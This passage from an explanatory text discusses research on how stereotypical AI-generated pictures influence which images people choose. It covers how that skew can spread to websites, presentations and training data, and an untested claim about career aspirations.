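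Generated pictures have a more direct effect on which picture people choose to use. *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (Gao, Xia and Zhong, 2025) studied this in five preregistered experiments on 2,994 US adults. People were more likely to choose a stereotypical picture when the set contained more of them. When people were made aware of the stereotypes, they avoided those they considered harmful, but not those they considered harmless.

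Part of this effect doesn't require people's beliefs to change. If three of four pictures show a male engineer, someone who picks one at random will choose a man 75 per cent of the time. The skew can then pass from the generator to a company's website or a school presentation, where many more people see it. Published pictures can also end up in later training data.

None of these experiments measured career aspirations. AlDahoul and colleagues suggest that skewed pictures could discourage people from entering a profession, and cite earlier research on role models, but they asked participants only about percentages. To test the suggestion, researchers would have to show some students skewed pictures and others balanced ones over a school year, then compare the courses or jobs they apply for.
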